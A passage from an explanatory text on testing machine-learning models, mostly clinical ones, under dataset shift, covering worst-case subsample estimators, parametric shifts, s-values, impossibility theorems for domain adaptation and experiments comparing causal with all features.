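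Local tests can also be imprecise. If 2% of patients have sepsis, a silent-mode test on 1,000 patients includes about 20 cases. A model that detects 16 of them has an estimated sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. Results from other hospitals are then a useful addition.

### The worst subsample of a single dataset

A developer with data from only one hospital can still ask what would happen if its practices changed. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, divide the variables into three groups: mutable variables W, variables F whose distribution stays fixed, and the rest, V. The joint distribution is then

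P(F) P(W | F) P(V | W, F),

and only P(W | F) may change. To study a change in test ordering, for example, W is whether a doctor ordered the test, and F contains the patient characteristics that guide that decision.

The developer also chooses a share q of the dataset. The method finds the subsample of that size with the highest average loss, on the condition that F has the same distribution in it as in the full data. Let μ(W, F) be the model's expected loss for patients with given values of W and F, and let h(W, F), between 0 and 1, be the fraction of those patients that the subsample includes. The worst-case loss is

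R_q = max over h of (1/q) E[ h(W, F) μ(W, F) ], where E[ h(W, F) | F ] = q for every value of F.

Suppose doctors order a test for half the patients at every level of severity. The model's loss is 0.1 for patients with the test and 0.5 for those without, so its average loss is 0.3. To find the worst 60% with severity fixed, the method takes all the untested patients at each level, who make up 50% of the total, and fills the remaining 10% with tested ones:

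R₀.₆ = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.43.

One in six patients in this subsample has the test, so 0.43 is also the expected loss at a hospital that has the same patients and orders the test for 17% of them at every level of severity.

Without the condition on F, the method could select an unrealistic set of patients. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the features of a real diagnostic model shift together, the 60% of patients for whom the model did worst had a very different age distribution from the full dataset, but when only test ordering could change, the age distribution stayed the same.

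### Estimating the worst-case loss

Searching over every possible h is impractical, but there is an equivalent dual formula:

R_q = min over η of E[ η(F) + (1/q) (μ(W, F) − η(F))₊ ],

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The best η(F) is a cut-off for patients with characteristics F. The subsample contains those whose expected loss is above it, and as many of those exactly at the cut-off as it needs to reach the right size. In the example the cut-off is 0.1, and the formula gives 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.43 again.

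The expected loss for similar patients, μ, is unknown because the data contain only one loss per patient. Using the individual losses instead would select the patients for whom the model happened to be wrong. If a model made random errors on 20% of cases, the "worst 20%" would have an error rate of 100%, although no change in hospital practice could produce that rate.

A developer can estimate μ with another machine-learning model, but such models tend to pull extreme values towards the average. Suppose the estimates in the example are 0.4 without the test and 0.2 with it. The dual formula then gives only 0.37. To correct this, Subbaswamy and colleagues add

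(1/q) × the average of h × (actual loss − estimated loss).

Here the correction is (0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.6 ≈ 0.07, which restores the right answer. The correction works because the estimates still rank untested patients above tested ones. If the ranking were wrong, the method would select the wrong patients and underestimate the worst case.

This is called a debiased estimator. Each patient's μ and η come from models fitted to other patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the error in R_q shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of patients, even if the estimates of μ and η improve more slowly than that. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, dispute the proof. They developed a similar estimator for the case where no variables are held fixed, and argue that the estimated cut-off needs a separate correction.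 But the true cut-off minimises the dual formula, so a small error in the estimated cut-off has almost no effect on the result. Their objection therefore doesn't seem to invalidate the estimator. Both groups agree that the uncorrected version is biased.

### A sepsis model at two hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis from 17 features. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, 2.1% of them by patients with sepsis. The researchers used a held-out sample of 10,000 patients for the evaluation. They let test ordering change but kept demographics and disease status fixed.

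They then checked the result at a second hospital with similar patients. Doctors there ordered laboratory tests for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at the first. The worst subsample of the first hospital's data had the same 23% ordering rate when it contained 39% of patients. The model's estimated accuracy in that subsample was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and they needed the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the subsample's size.

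In the smaller subsamples, where the model performed worse, test orders were less closely associated with sepsis, so the model is likely to do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. However, doubling the ordering rate did little harm to its performance. A second model, trained with graph surgery to be stable under changes in test ordering, outperformed the first in the worst subsamples, and the difference was significant when they contained 10% of patients or fewer.

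The original model was also more accurate than qSOFA, a simple bedside score, in every subsample examined. But accuracy is a weak measure for a rare disease. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right for about 98% of patients under every shift in this test, because the test held disease status fixed. Small subsamples are also unreliable, since the worst 5% of 10,000 patients would include only about ten with sepsis.

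### Choosing a model by its worst subgroup

Some developers may find it easier to set a limit on the loss than to choose q. Li and colleagues calculate the smallest share of the population for which the worst subgroup's average loss stays within that limit, and they call this share a certificate of robustness. In the example with the test, a limit of 0.4 gives a certificate of 67%. Every subgroup at least that large has an average loss within the limit, but some smaller ones don't.

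One study compared four models that predict the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin, using data from 4,788 patients and measuring how each model did in its worst subgroups. Linear regression did about as well as the more complex models, even in the 5% of patients where the models did worst. But for all four models, the loss in small subgroups was up to six times the average.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether models' worst-subgroup losses on old data could predict which model would do best later. They calculated these losses for models that classified land use in satellite images from 2003 to 2013, then tested the models on images from 2016 to 2018.

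| Model | Earlier accuracy | Earlier average loss | Later accuracy | Later accuracy, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

A developer who compared average losses on the earlier images would have chosen the IRM model, which had the lowest accuracy on the later ones. CLIP had by far the lowest loss in the worst subgroups of the earlier images, and it did best on the later ones. Li and colleagues included CLIP because other researchers had already found it robust, so its result is weaker evidence than a prediction about an unfamiliar model would be.

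### When the worst subsample is implausible

The worst subsample may represent a hospital that could not exist. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which half the patients are sick. Doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, and a model that uses the order and the result is 75% accurate. With the proportion of sick patients held fixed, the worst 20% subsample contains only healthy patients who had the test and sick patients who did not. The model is 16% accurate on this subsample, but no hospital would test all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones. Any worst-case subsample smaller than 27% has the same unrealistic makeup.

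Thams and colleagues instead describe the shift with a few parameters. If a(Y) is the current log odds that a patient with disease status Y has the test, the new probability is

P_δ(test | Y) = σ( a(Y) + δ₀ + δ₁Y ),

where σ converts log odds to a probability. Changing δ₀ makes testing more or less common for everyone, and δ₁ adds a further change for sick patients. The developer sets limits on these parameters and looks for the worst shift within them.

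| Limits | Worst shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Test all healthy patients and no sick ones | 16% |
| δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Test nobody | 50% |
| δ₁ = 0, overall testing falls by at most 20 points | Test 49% of sick and 11% of healthy patients | 69% |

They suggest that developers show experts each worst shift and its loss, and tighten the limits if the shift is unrealistic. This gives developers much more control over which shifts they test, but makes it easy to keep tightening the limits until the model passes. It would be safer for the experts to judge whether the shift is realistic before they see the loss.

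To find the worst shift quickly, Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near the current distribution:

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ.

The gradient g and the matrix H are covariances that a developer can estimate from source data. If W is binary and its log odds change by the same δ for everyone,

g = E[ cov(ℓ, W | F) ] and H = E[ cov(ℓ, (W − E[W | F])² | F) ].

In the earlier example, where half the patients had a test, g is −0.1 and H is zero, so the approximate loss is 0.3 − 0.1δ. If testing falls to 30%, δ is −0.85 and the approximation gives 0.385, close to the true 0.38. If testing falls to 5%, it gives 0.59, but the true loss is 0.48 and cannot exceed 0.5. The approximation is therefore suitable only for modest shifts. It is exact, however, for linear models whose variables shift in their means, and the worst-case loss can then be the same one that anchor regression minimises.

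The main alternative is to reweight the source cases to imitate each possible shift, but the estimates become erratic when a few cases have very large weights. Thams and colleagues compared the two approaches on a model that classifies gender from artificial images of faces. They could generate new images after changing how often attributes such as baldness or lipstick occurred, so they knew the true effect of each shift. Over 100 runs, the approximation took 0.01 seconds on average and reweighting took 2.14 seconds. The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96% of runs. On average, its shifts reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, and the predicted accuracy was 86.3%. For the shifts found by reweighting, the predicted accuracy was 82.1%, but the true accuracy was 88.9%.

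The method requires the developer to record the attributes that may change and to know which other attributes influence them. It cannot represent changes such as a new camera that makes the same face look different in images. Thams and colleagues regard it as complementary to testing on the worst subsample, which requires fewer assumptions about the form of the shift. If a model does well even on that subsample, nobody needs to argue about which shifts are plausible.

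### How large a shift would change the conclusion

A developer can also reverse the question and look for the smallest shift that would overturn a result. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, do this for a statistical quantity θ, such as an average or a regression coefficient. They measure how far a new distribution P is from the source P₀ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, the average under P of log(P/P₀). The s-value is

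s = max exp( −D(P ‖ P₀) ) over all distributions P for which θ(P) = 0.

A value near 1 means that a tiny shift could change the sign of θ, and a value of 0 means that no shift of the permitted kind could. When θ is the mean of a variable Z, the value is the lowest E[exp(λZ)] over all real numbers λ. A directional version lets only the distribution of chosen variables change.

They illustrate it with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same regression slope (0.5) and the same p-value (0.002). In one of them the points follow a curve, so a different range of X could flatten or reverse the slope. That dataset's s-value for shifts in X is 0.63, while the other three have an s-value of 0.

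To apply this to a model, let θ be its expected loss minus the highest acceptable loss. In the example with the test, suppose the highest acceptable loss is 0.4 and only the testing rate can change. The loss reaches this limit when testing falls from 50% to 25%, which gives an s-value of 0.88. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, but say any threshold should depend on the shifts a user expects. For s to fall to 0.6 here, the loss would have to stay under the limit until testing dropped below 5%. Reporting the 25% directly would be more useful to a hospital than the s-value or the threshold. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a later measure that uses the divergence itself, which is 0.13 here.

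### Changes in the records and in hidden variables

Subsampling and reweighting can change how common each kind of record is, but not what a record contains. To imitate the miscalibrated heart-rate monitors described earlier, a developer has to alter the readings. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) allows both kinds of change. Its method assigns one penalty to reweighting cases and another to altering their values, then searches for the combination with the lowest total penalty that pushes the model's loss past a limit.

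*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing healthcare models before deployment, includes a simpler check. The developer changes each patient's record in ways that should not matter clinically and counts how many decisions change. This is the perturbation flip rate:

flip rate = share of patients whose yes-or-no decision changes.

The framework averages this rate over a set of changes and combines it with other tests the model must pass. A low rate is reassuring only about the changes the developer thought of.

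Unrecorded variables are harder to test because nobody knows their values. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calculates a model's worst-case performance in the target environment, given stated limits on how much these variables can matter. The result depends heavily on the limits, which the data alone cannot determine.

Developers can also test the evaluation method itself. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) does this for a method that estimates how a fixed prediction rule will perform in a new population when some source outcomes are missing. In simulations, the researchers broke each of the method's assumptions by a controlled amount. For example, they removed every outcome from one extreme of the source data, and moved part of the target population to a region where the source had few cases. Developers can do the same to find which assumption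 an estimate depends on most.

### Situations absent from the data

Subbaswamy and colleagues note that their method can change how often events occur but cannot evaluate situations absent from the data. For example, emergency department records cannot reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care, because different things happen to patients there. The parametric shifts that Thams and colleagues use have the same limit, because anything with zero probability before the shift still has zero probability after it.

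Even possible situations may be too rare to evaluate. In the small model, where X2 = θY + h, suppose θ is 1 in the source and −1 at a new hospital. A patient with Y = 2 would typically have an X2 of −2 at the new hospital, but only about one such patient in 30,000 has a value that low in the source. No subsample of a reasonable size would resemble the new hospital, and reweighting would rely on a few very unusual patients.

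Having several environments helps only if they differ in the ways the deployment data will. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) compared methods for predicting gene activity. When the test data shifted only in directions already seen in training, anchor regression was among the best methods. Once some shifts were in new directions, it did worse than ordinary regression. Leave-one-environment-out validation on the training data could not have revealed this, because none of the held-out environments would have contained the new shifts.

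Extrapolating beyond such data requires assumptions about how the variables are related. The pneumonia data covered only hospital patients, so neither holding out some of the 78 hospitals nor reweighting their patients could have shown how people with asthma would fare at home. A silent trial could not have shown this either, because doctors would have continued to send those patients to intensive care.

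## Deciding whether a failure can be prevented during development

No analysis of the source data could have settled the question about asthma, but in other cases a causal graph or data from a second hospital would have been enough to prevent a failure. A developer who can tell which situation they face knows whether to keep working on the model or change the plan for using it.

### Why no method works without assumptions

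Suppose a model will be used only on patients whose records differ, even slightly, from every record in the training data. Suppose also that two hospitals have the same set of patient records, but every patient at the first has the disease and no patient at the second does. Both hospitals are consistent with the training data. Every yes-or-no prediction that is right at one hospital is wrong at the other, so the model's error rates at the two hospitals add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. A better algorithm or a larger training sample would not change this.

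Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this argument into theorems about yes-or-no classification. They give the developer labelled cases from the source and unlabelled cases from the target, and examine three common assumptions:

- **Covariate shift:** P(Y | X) is the same in the source and the target.
- **Similar inputs:** the source and the target give nearly the same probability to any region where two classifiers of the chosen type could disagree.
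- **A good joint classifier:** some classifier h of the chosen type has a low value of λ = error in the source + error in the target.

Combining covariate shift with only one of the other two assumptions does not guarantee a low error rate on the target. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, some target satisfies both assumptions but gives the algorithm at least an even chance of an error rate of 50% or more. The proofs assume mild conditions on the type of classifier, and linear classifiers meet them.

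In one proof, each patient has a reading on a numerical scale. The source patients all have odd-numbered readings and are healthy. The target patients all have even-numbered readings and are either all sick or all healthy. Any stretch of the scale contains nearly the same share of each group, so the inputs are similar. Covariate shift holds automatically because no reading occurs in both groups.

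Ordinary training on source data is enough when the source and target inputs have similar distributions and a single classifier of the chosen type does well on both. Also assuming covariate shift does not help in this case. The source and target errors of any classifier of that type differ by at most the distance between the input distributions plus λ, the lowest combined source and target error that a single classifier of that type can achieve. A developer can estimate the distance from unlabelled data but cannot check λ without labels from the target.

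Ben-David and colleagues also show how reweighting can go wrong. Suppose source patients are spread evenly over a risk score from 0 to 1, and all of them recover except those with scores between 0.7 and 0.9. The model must predict recovery below some cut-off and no recovery above it. The best cut-off is 0.7, which is wrong only for the top 10% of patients. The target hospital has only patients with scores above 0.9. Reweighting counts only the source patients with those scores, who all recovered, so it moves the cut-off to 1. This reduces the error from 100% to zero if the target patients also recover, but raises it from zero to 100% if they don't. The developer can't tell which will happen, because the available data are the same in both cases.

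Such examples are artificial, since the risk of disease rarely jumps back and forth between neighbouring readings. But ruling out such jumps is an assumption, and according to Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, even under strong assumptions the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of these cases can be unlabelled ones from the target.

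### Five conditions for prevention

A developer can expect to prevent a failure in advance if the following conditions hold:

1. The developer anticipated the shift.
2. Some informative relation between the features and the target survives it.
3. The source data are sufficient to estimate that relation.
4. The target environment stays within the range of the training data, or the developer knows what form the relation takes beyond it.
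5. If an algorithm chooses the features from data alone, the source environments already differ in whatever will differ later.

Cancer staging shows how easily a developer can miss a shift. Butler and colleagues describe the "Will Rogers" phenomenon, in which more sensitive diagnostic tools move patients between disease stages without any change in their health. Suppose a hospital has 100 early-stage patients, of whom 80 have a 90% chance of survival and 20 have undetected tumours elsewhere and a 50% chance. Another 100 patients are at a late stage and have a 30% chance. A new scanner finds the hidden tumours, so doctors reclassify those 20 patients as late-stage. Survival rises from 82% to 90% in the early stage and from 30% to 33% in the late stage, although no patient's chance of survival has changed. A model trained on the old stages now underestimates survival in both groups. A developer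 who had not thought about scanners would have had no reason to mark the stage as mutable.

Developers can also anticipate a shift but misjudge its limits. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) compares the causal function, which describes how the features affect Y, with a predictor that has the lowest worst-case risk over a stated set of shifts. That predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal function's if the real shifts belong to the set, but it can be higher if they don't.

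Sometimes no informative features remain once the unstable ones are removed. In the small model, suppose X1 has variance 1 and nobody recorded it. X2 is then the only feature, and its relation to Y depends on θ. If θ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, predicting Y as b times X2 gives an average squared error of 2 + 3b². The best choice is b = 0, which is stable but useless because it predicts the mean for everyone.

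A relation can also stay the same under dataset shift and still be impossible to estimate from the source data. Suppose a drug shortens hospital stays, but doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, and nobody recorded how sick they were. A new hospital will set doses by a protocol that ignores severity, so a model for that hospital has to use the effect of the dose alone. The source data mix that effect with the effect of severity, which makes it "not identifiable" in the terminology of graph surgery.

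One more variable can solve this problem. Suppose the prescribing software at two hospitals with similar patients suggests different doses. The average dose is 1 unit at one hospital and 3 units at the other, and the average stay is 10 days and 6 days. The effect of the drug is then

(6 − 10) / (3 − 1) = −2 days per unit.

Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. It works only if the choice of software is unrelated to severity and affects the length of stay only through the dose.

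Knowing the effect of the dose may still not be enough if the shift involves the hidden confounder in a new way. Christiansen and colleagues prove this with a model that fits the same example. Suppose one standard deviation of severity adds a day to the stay. A third hospital gives one unit of the drug for each point on its own severity scale, where one standard deviation equals σ points. The best prediction at this hospital then changes by −2 + 1/σ days per unit of dose. This is −1 if σ = 1 and +8 if σ = 0.1, although the source data are the same in both cases.

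### Predicting beyond the range of the data

Suppose a developer knows exactly how average blood pressure depends on age between 20 and 70, and a clinic wants to use the developer's model for 90-year-olds. Christiansen and colleagues prove that no guarantee is possible if the relation could be any continuous function. Whatever the model predicts, some continuous function fits the source data perfectly and makes the model's worst-case risk exceed the lowest achievable worst-case risk by any chosen amount.

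A limit on how steep the relation can be gives a limit on the error. If it cannot change by more than K per year of age, two functions that agree at age 70 can differ by at most 2Kδ at age 70 + δ. When the shifts break any link between the features and hidden confounders, this gives

excess worst-case risk ≤ 4K²δ²,

where δ is the greatest distance from the training range. With K = 1 mmHg per year, the predicted average could be wrong by up to 10 mmHg at age 75 and 40 mmHg at age 90. A limit of this kind also rules out the odd-and-even construction, because risk could not jump between neighbouring readings.

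Knowing the form of the relation can remove the limit on distance. If the relation is a straight line, its values between ages 20 and 70 determine it at every age. A model can then work in a target environment that is statistically very far from the source, so distance alone is a poor guide to whether a failure is preventable. Christiansen and colleagues' own method, NILE, assumes that the relation continues in a straight line beyond the training range. The developer cannot test that assumption on the source data and has to justify it from other knowledge.

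A similar problem arises when an algorithm chooses the features. Suppose all five source hospitals use the same brand of heart monitor. An algorithm searching for stable features may select the heart-rate reading, even though a sixth hospital's monitors give different readings. A developer with a causal graph could have marked the reading as mutable without seeing another brand. Even when the source hospitals differ in the relevant way, an environment absent from training can push the features outside their previous range, as Christiansen and colleagues point out, and the model must again extrapolate.

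### When a changing feature belongs in the model

Developers can also lose an informative relation by removing the wrong feature. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, study models that diagnose a disease Y from a measurement X, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG). A further variable V, such as age, affects both:

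S → V → Y → X, with V → X

Here P(Y | X, V) is stable because V blocks both paths from S, but P(Y | X) is generally unstable. It would therefore be a mistake to make the model's features independent of age just because the age distribution differs between hospitals.

For example, suppose 10% of younger patients and 40% of older ones have heart disease, and an abnormal ECG is eight times as common in people with the disease as in those without it, at any age. After an abnormal ECG, the probability of disease is 47% for a younger patient and 84% for an older one at every hospital. A model without age, trained where half the patients are older, predicts 73% for every patient with an abnormal ECG. But the correct average for these patients is 82% at a hospital where 90% of all patients are older, and 54% at one where 10% are. Forcing the features to have the same distribution in both age groups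 would not help, because it would hide part of the evidence that more of the older patients are ill.

In one simulation by Blaas and colleagues, a high reading indicated disease in one group of patients and a low reading did in the other. The second group made up 40% of the training population. When that group exceeded 80% of the target population, a model without the group variable did worse than guessing. A method that made the features independent of the group was not reliably better. A model that included the group variable remained as good as one fitted to the target population.

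The advice changes if V does not cause Y and only a hidden confounder links them. If the association between V and Y varies while the overall rate of disease stays the same, neither P(Y | X) nor P(Y | X, V) is stable in general, and including V can do harm. A developer with some data on V and Y from the target can check whether P(Y | V) has changed. Without such data, the developer has to rely on medical knowledge.

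Blaas and colleagues also tested the idea on a public collection of 21,837 ECG recordings. They raised the share of patients over 74 in the test data from 25% to as much as 90%. Including age brought small and inconsistent improvements and did not reduce the AUC. Because they created the shift by resampling patients by age, the rate of disease within each age group stayed nearly constant. Real hospitals may also differ in those rates, and then including age would not be enough.

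### Records that depend on local practice

With clinical data, several of the five conditions are often hard to meet at once. Doctors want to know about a patient's underlying illness, such as damaged heart muscle, but the record contains only the tests someone chose to order, at the times they chose, using local equipment. Almost any recorded feature may therefore be mutable. Removing every mutable feature could leave a model with little information, as happened when Subbaswamy and Saria protected their intensive care model against every possible shift.

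Some failures have simpler causes that a developer can prevent without a theory of dataset shift. A sepsis model may have learned to predict sepsis from antibiotics that doctors started because they already suspected it. Two hospitals may use different codes for the same laboratory test. Users may want to know something different from what the model predicts, as with the pneumonia models.

For the differences that remain, a developer can divide the model in two. Each hospital trains its own version of the first part, which converts local records into estimates of the patient's condition. All the hospitals share the second part, which makes predictions from those estimates. De Fauw and colleagues built such a model for eye disease. One network mapped the layers of tissue in a retinal scan, and another used the map to recommend whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The error rate was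 5.5% on scans from the original type of machine and 46% on scans from a different type. Retraining only the first network reduced the error rate on the different type to 3%. This was possible because experts could label the tissue layers, whereas most patient records have no labels for the underlying condition.

### Limiting the error when prevention is incomplete

When the five conditions only partly hold, a developer can still use the partial transportability method from Jalaldoust and colleagues to look for an upper limit on the error.

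A simplified version of the coloured digits shows how to find such a limit. Suppose a digit's shape and colour each indicate label 0 or label 1, and the labels are equally common. Shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time in every environment, but the rule for assigning colours may change in any way. For a model that uses colour, the worst rule gives every digit the colour of the wrong label.

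| Model's prediction | Error when the label is 1 | Error when the label is 0 | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Follow the colour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Predict 1 if either cue indicates 1 | 25% | 100% | 62.5% |

With real images, nobody can list the possible environments by hand, so Jalaldoust and colleagues used neural networks to search for the worst one consistent with the diagram and the source data. They estimated a worst-case error of about 95% for ordinary training, 65% for invariant risk minimisation and 25% for a model trained on greyscale images.

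The same search can improve a model. The developer finds the worst environment for the current model, generates data from it, retrains the model to do well in all the environments found so far, and repeats. With the digits, green almost always meant label 1 in the first environment the search produced, and red almost always meant label 1 in the next. A model trained on both learned to ignore colour, and its worst-case error was about 25%, the lowest possible. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the other methods is uneven, because only their method received the diagram.

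A search for the worst-case error can also stop before it reaches the true maximum, which makes the computed limit too low. In the paper's simulated example, the search put the worst-case error of predicting from the feature Z at 5%, although the diagram allows an error of 10%. A computed limit is therefore worth checking against a bad case worked out by hand.

### What near-optimal performance everywhere requires

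A more ambitious goal is to do almost as well as possible in every environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, this requires a causal model. They measure an agent's performance by its regret:

regret = expected utility of the best decision rule − expected utility of the agent's rule.

If an agent's regret is at most δ under every shift in a large enough family, an observer can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the utility. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and if the agent always decides optimally, the model is exact. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can find decisions with low regret.

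The proof looks for the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that predicting "disease" scores a points more on average than predicting "healthy" under shift A, and b points fewer under shift B. If shift A occurs with probability p and shift B otherwise, an optimal agent changes its prediction where

p·a = (1 − p)·b.

If the change occurs at p = 0.25, a must be three times b. Repeating this with many mixtures of shifts shows how the variables affect one another.

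The theorem requires the agent to cope with a very large family of shifts in every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe. A shift can fix a variable at a value, add a constant to it, or transform it in some other way that depends only on its own value. It can also be a random mixture of such changes. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred and that the best decision depends on the distribution of the data. There are rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes only the spread of the outcome and never the best decision.

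This family does not include selection bias, changes in the set of variables or changes in the agent's goal. The theorem also assumes that the decision does not affect the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect they could relax this assumption. It holds for labelling an X-ray but not for deciding whether to admit a patient with pneumonia, because admission changes the risk of death. A later paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), proves that an optimal agent concerned only with immediate results does not need to learn how its actions change the environment.

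The theorem applies to agents that adapt to each environment, while a stable predictor stays the same, so the theorem does not imply that every stable predictor contains a causal model. In the small model, the predictor X1 is stable, but its regret is large wherever X2 is strongly related to Y.

With only data on X and Y from one source, a developer generally cannot tell which variable causes the other, so no algorithm can use that data to guarantee low regret under every shift in both variables. Unlabelled data from the target could help, because a change in Y alters the distribution of X only if Y affects X.

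### Choosing a remedy

The remedy depends on which condition failed. Collecting a variable or adding an environment can make prevention possible, but both take time and may require new agreements with hospitals. Local adaptation usually needs outcomes from the place where people will use the model. Restricting use is quicker. For example, the software could withhold predictions for patients older than anyone in the training data. Monitoring is necessary when nobody foresaw the shift, but it detects a failure only after the model has started making mistakes.

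| Failed condition | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer did not anticipate the shift | A new scanner changes how doctors stage cancer | Monitor accuracy and calibration after deployment |
| No informative relation survives | X2 is the only feature, and θ changes sign | Adapt locally, using outcomes from the target environment |
| The source data cannot determine the relation | Unrecorded severity affects both the dose and the length of stay | Collect a variable, either the confounder or an instrument |
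| The target is outside the training range, and the form of the relation is unknown | A model trained on ages 20 to 70 meets patients aged 90 | Restrict use to the range of the training data |
| The source environments do not differ in what will later differ | Every source hospital uses the same brand of monitor | Add an environment that uses another brand |

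## What happened when stable features were tried on real data

Researchers can choose the size of the shift in a simulation, but not the differences between real hospitals, schools or states. A stable model helps only if those differences are large and affect the mechanisms it was designed to guard against. The bike rental experiments gave mixed results. In later comparisons on larger datasets, ordinary models that use every feature mostly did better, although one method that limits unstable relations without dropping features has brought small gains on intensive care data.

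### Causal features against all features

The largest test is Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), which used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from TableShift, a 2023 benchmark that divides tables of personal data into environments. Its creators had already found that no special training method reliably beat ordinary training on it, a result similar to DomainBed's for images. Nastl and Hardt tested instead whether the choice of features mattered.

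They sorted the features by hand, using published research and a medical practitioner's advice:

- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature.
- **Arguably causal:** all the causal features, plus any others that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them.
- **Anti-causal:** the target almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.

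One task was to predict whether a person has diabetes, with race defining the environments. Education, former smoking, sex and marital status counted as causal. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes have reason to change their habits. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for dataset shift. They chose each model's settings by its accuracy in the training environments, then tested the model on held-out cases from those environments and on cases from new ones. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both tests or were within the margin of error of it. Accuracy differed between the feature sets by at most about one percentage point for diabetes, but by about 20 points for income in the new environments.

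Using only causal features also did not generally reduce the drop in accuracy when a model moved to a new setting, which it could have done even if the model was less accurate everywhere. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all the features than with only the causal ones. The causal features gave a smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In seven of the tasks, models with only causal features did little better than predicting the more common outcome every time.

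The most surprising result came from the five tasks that had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features were no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environments. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environments in all five tasks.

Algorithms did no better than experts at finding useful causes. Nastl and Hardt tried IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments, and none outperformed ordinary training on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of the six tasks where they applied it. The PC algorithm, which infers a graph from conditional independences, returned causes in 4 of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause, although this is more plausibly a result.

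### Causes are not the same as stable features

These results are strong evidence against the simple advice to use only known causes, but weaker evidence against stable sets, because direct causes are guaranteed to form a stable set only if none is missing. Nastl and Hardt's cautious definition left out many likely direct causes, which is clear from the number of features in each set.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
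|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Omitting a cause can make a model less stable. Suppose Y = X1 + C + e, where the three terms are independent with variance 1, and the mean of C rises from 0 in the source to 2 in the target. A model that uses both X1 and C has an expected squared error of 1 in both source and target. If the developer leaves out C because its causal direction is uncertain, the error is 2 in the source and 6 in the target. This could explain why accuracy often fell more with the causal features than with all features.

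For sepsis, the arguably causal set contains 39 of the 40 features, so comparing it with the full set can reveal very little. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the fall in accuracy was indistinguishable between the two sets.

Neither set was chosen by working out which mechanisms differ between the environments. A developer with a selection diagram would keep an effect of the target, such as X3 in the small model, if the mechanism that produces it does not change. The developer might also have to drop a cause that shares a hidden confounder with the target. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their causal features may be confounded.

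They also checked whether missorting the features could have changed the result. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets in each task. Almost none of these sets clearly outperformed the full set. This check is useful because it doesn't rely on anyone's causal judgement, but it would miss some stable sets. If each feature had an even chance of being in a subset, about 250 of the 500 would leave out any given harmful feature. If five features were harmful, only about 16 subsets would leave out all of them, and those would also lack about half of the useful features.

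The exception was a task from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system, where the model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. All the feature subsets that did better than the full set left out the skill the question tests, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether the answer is right, so the one feature that clearly harmed generalisation was a cause of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this. Perhaps some skills were rare in the training data, so the model had learned little about how hard they were.

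### Mild shifts and changing mechanisms

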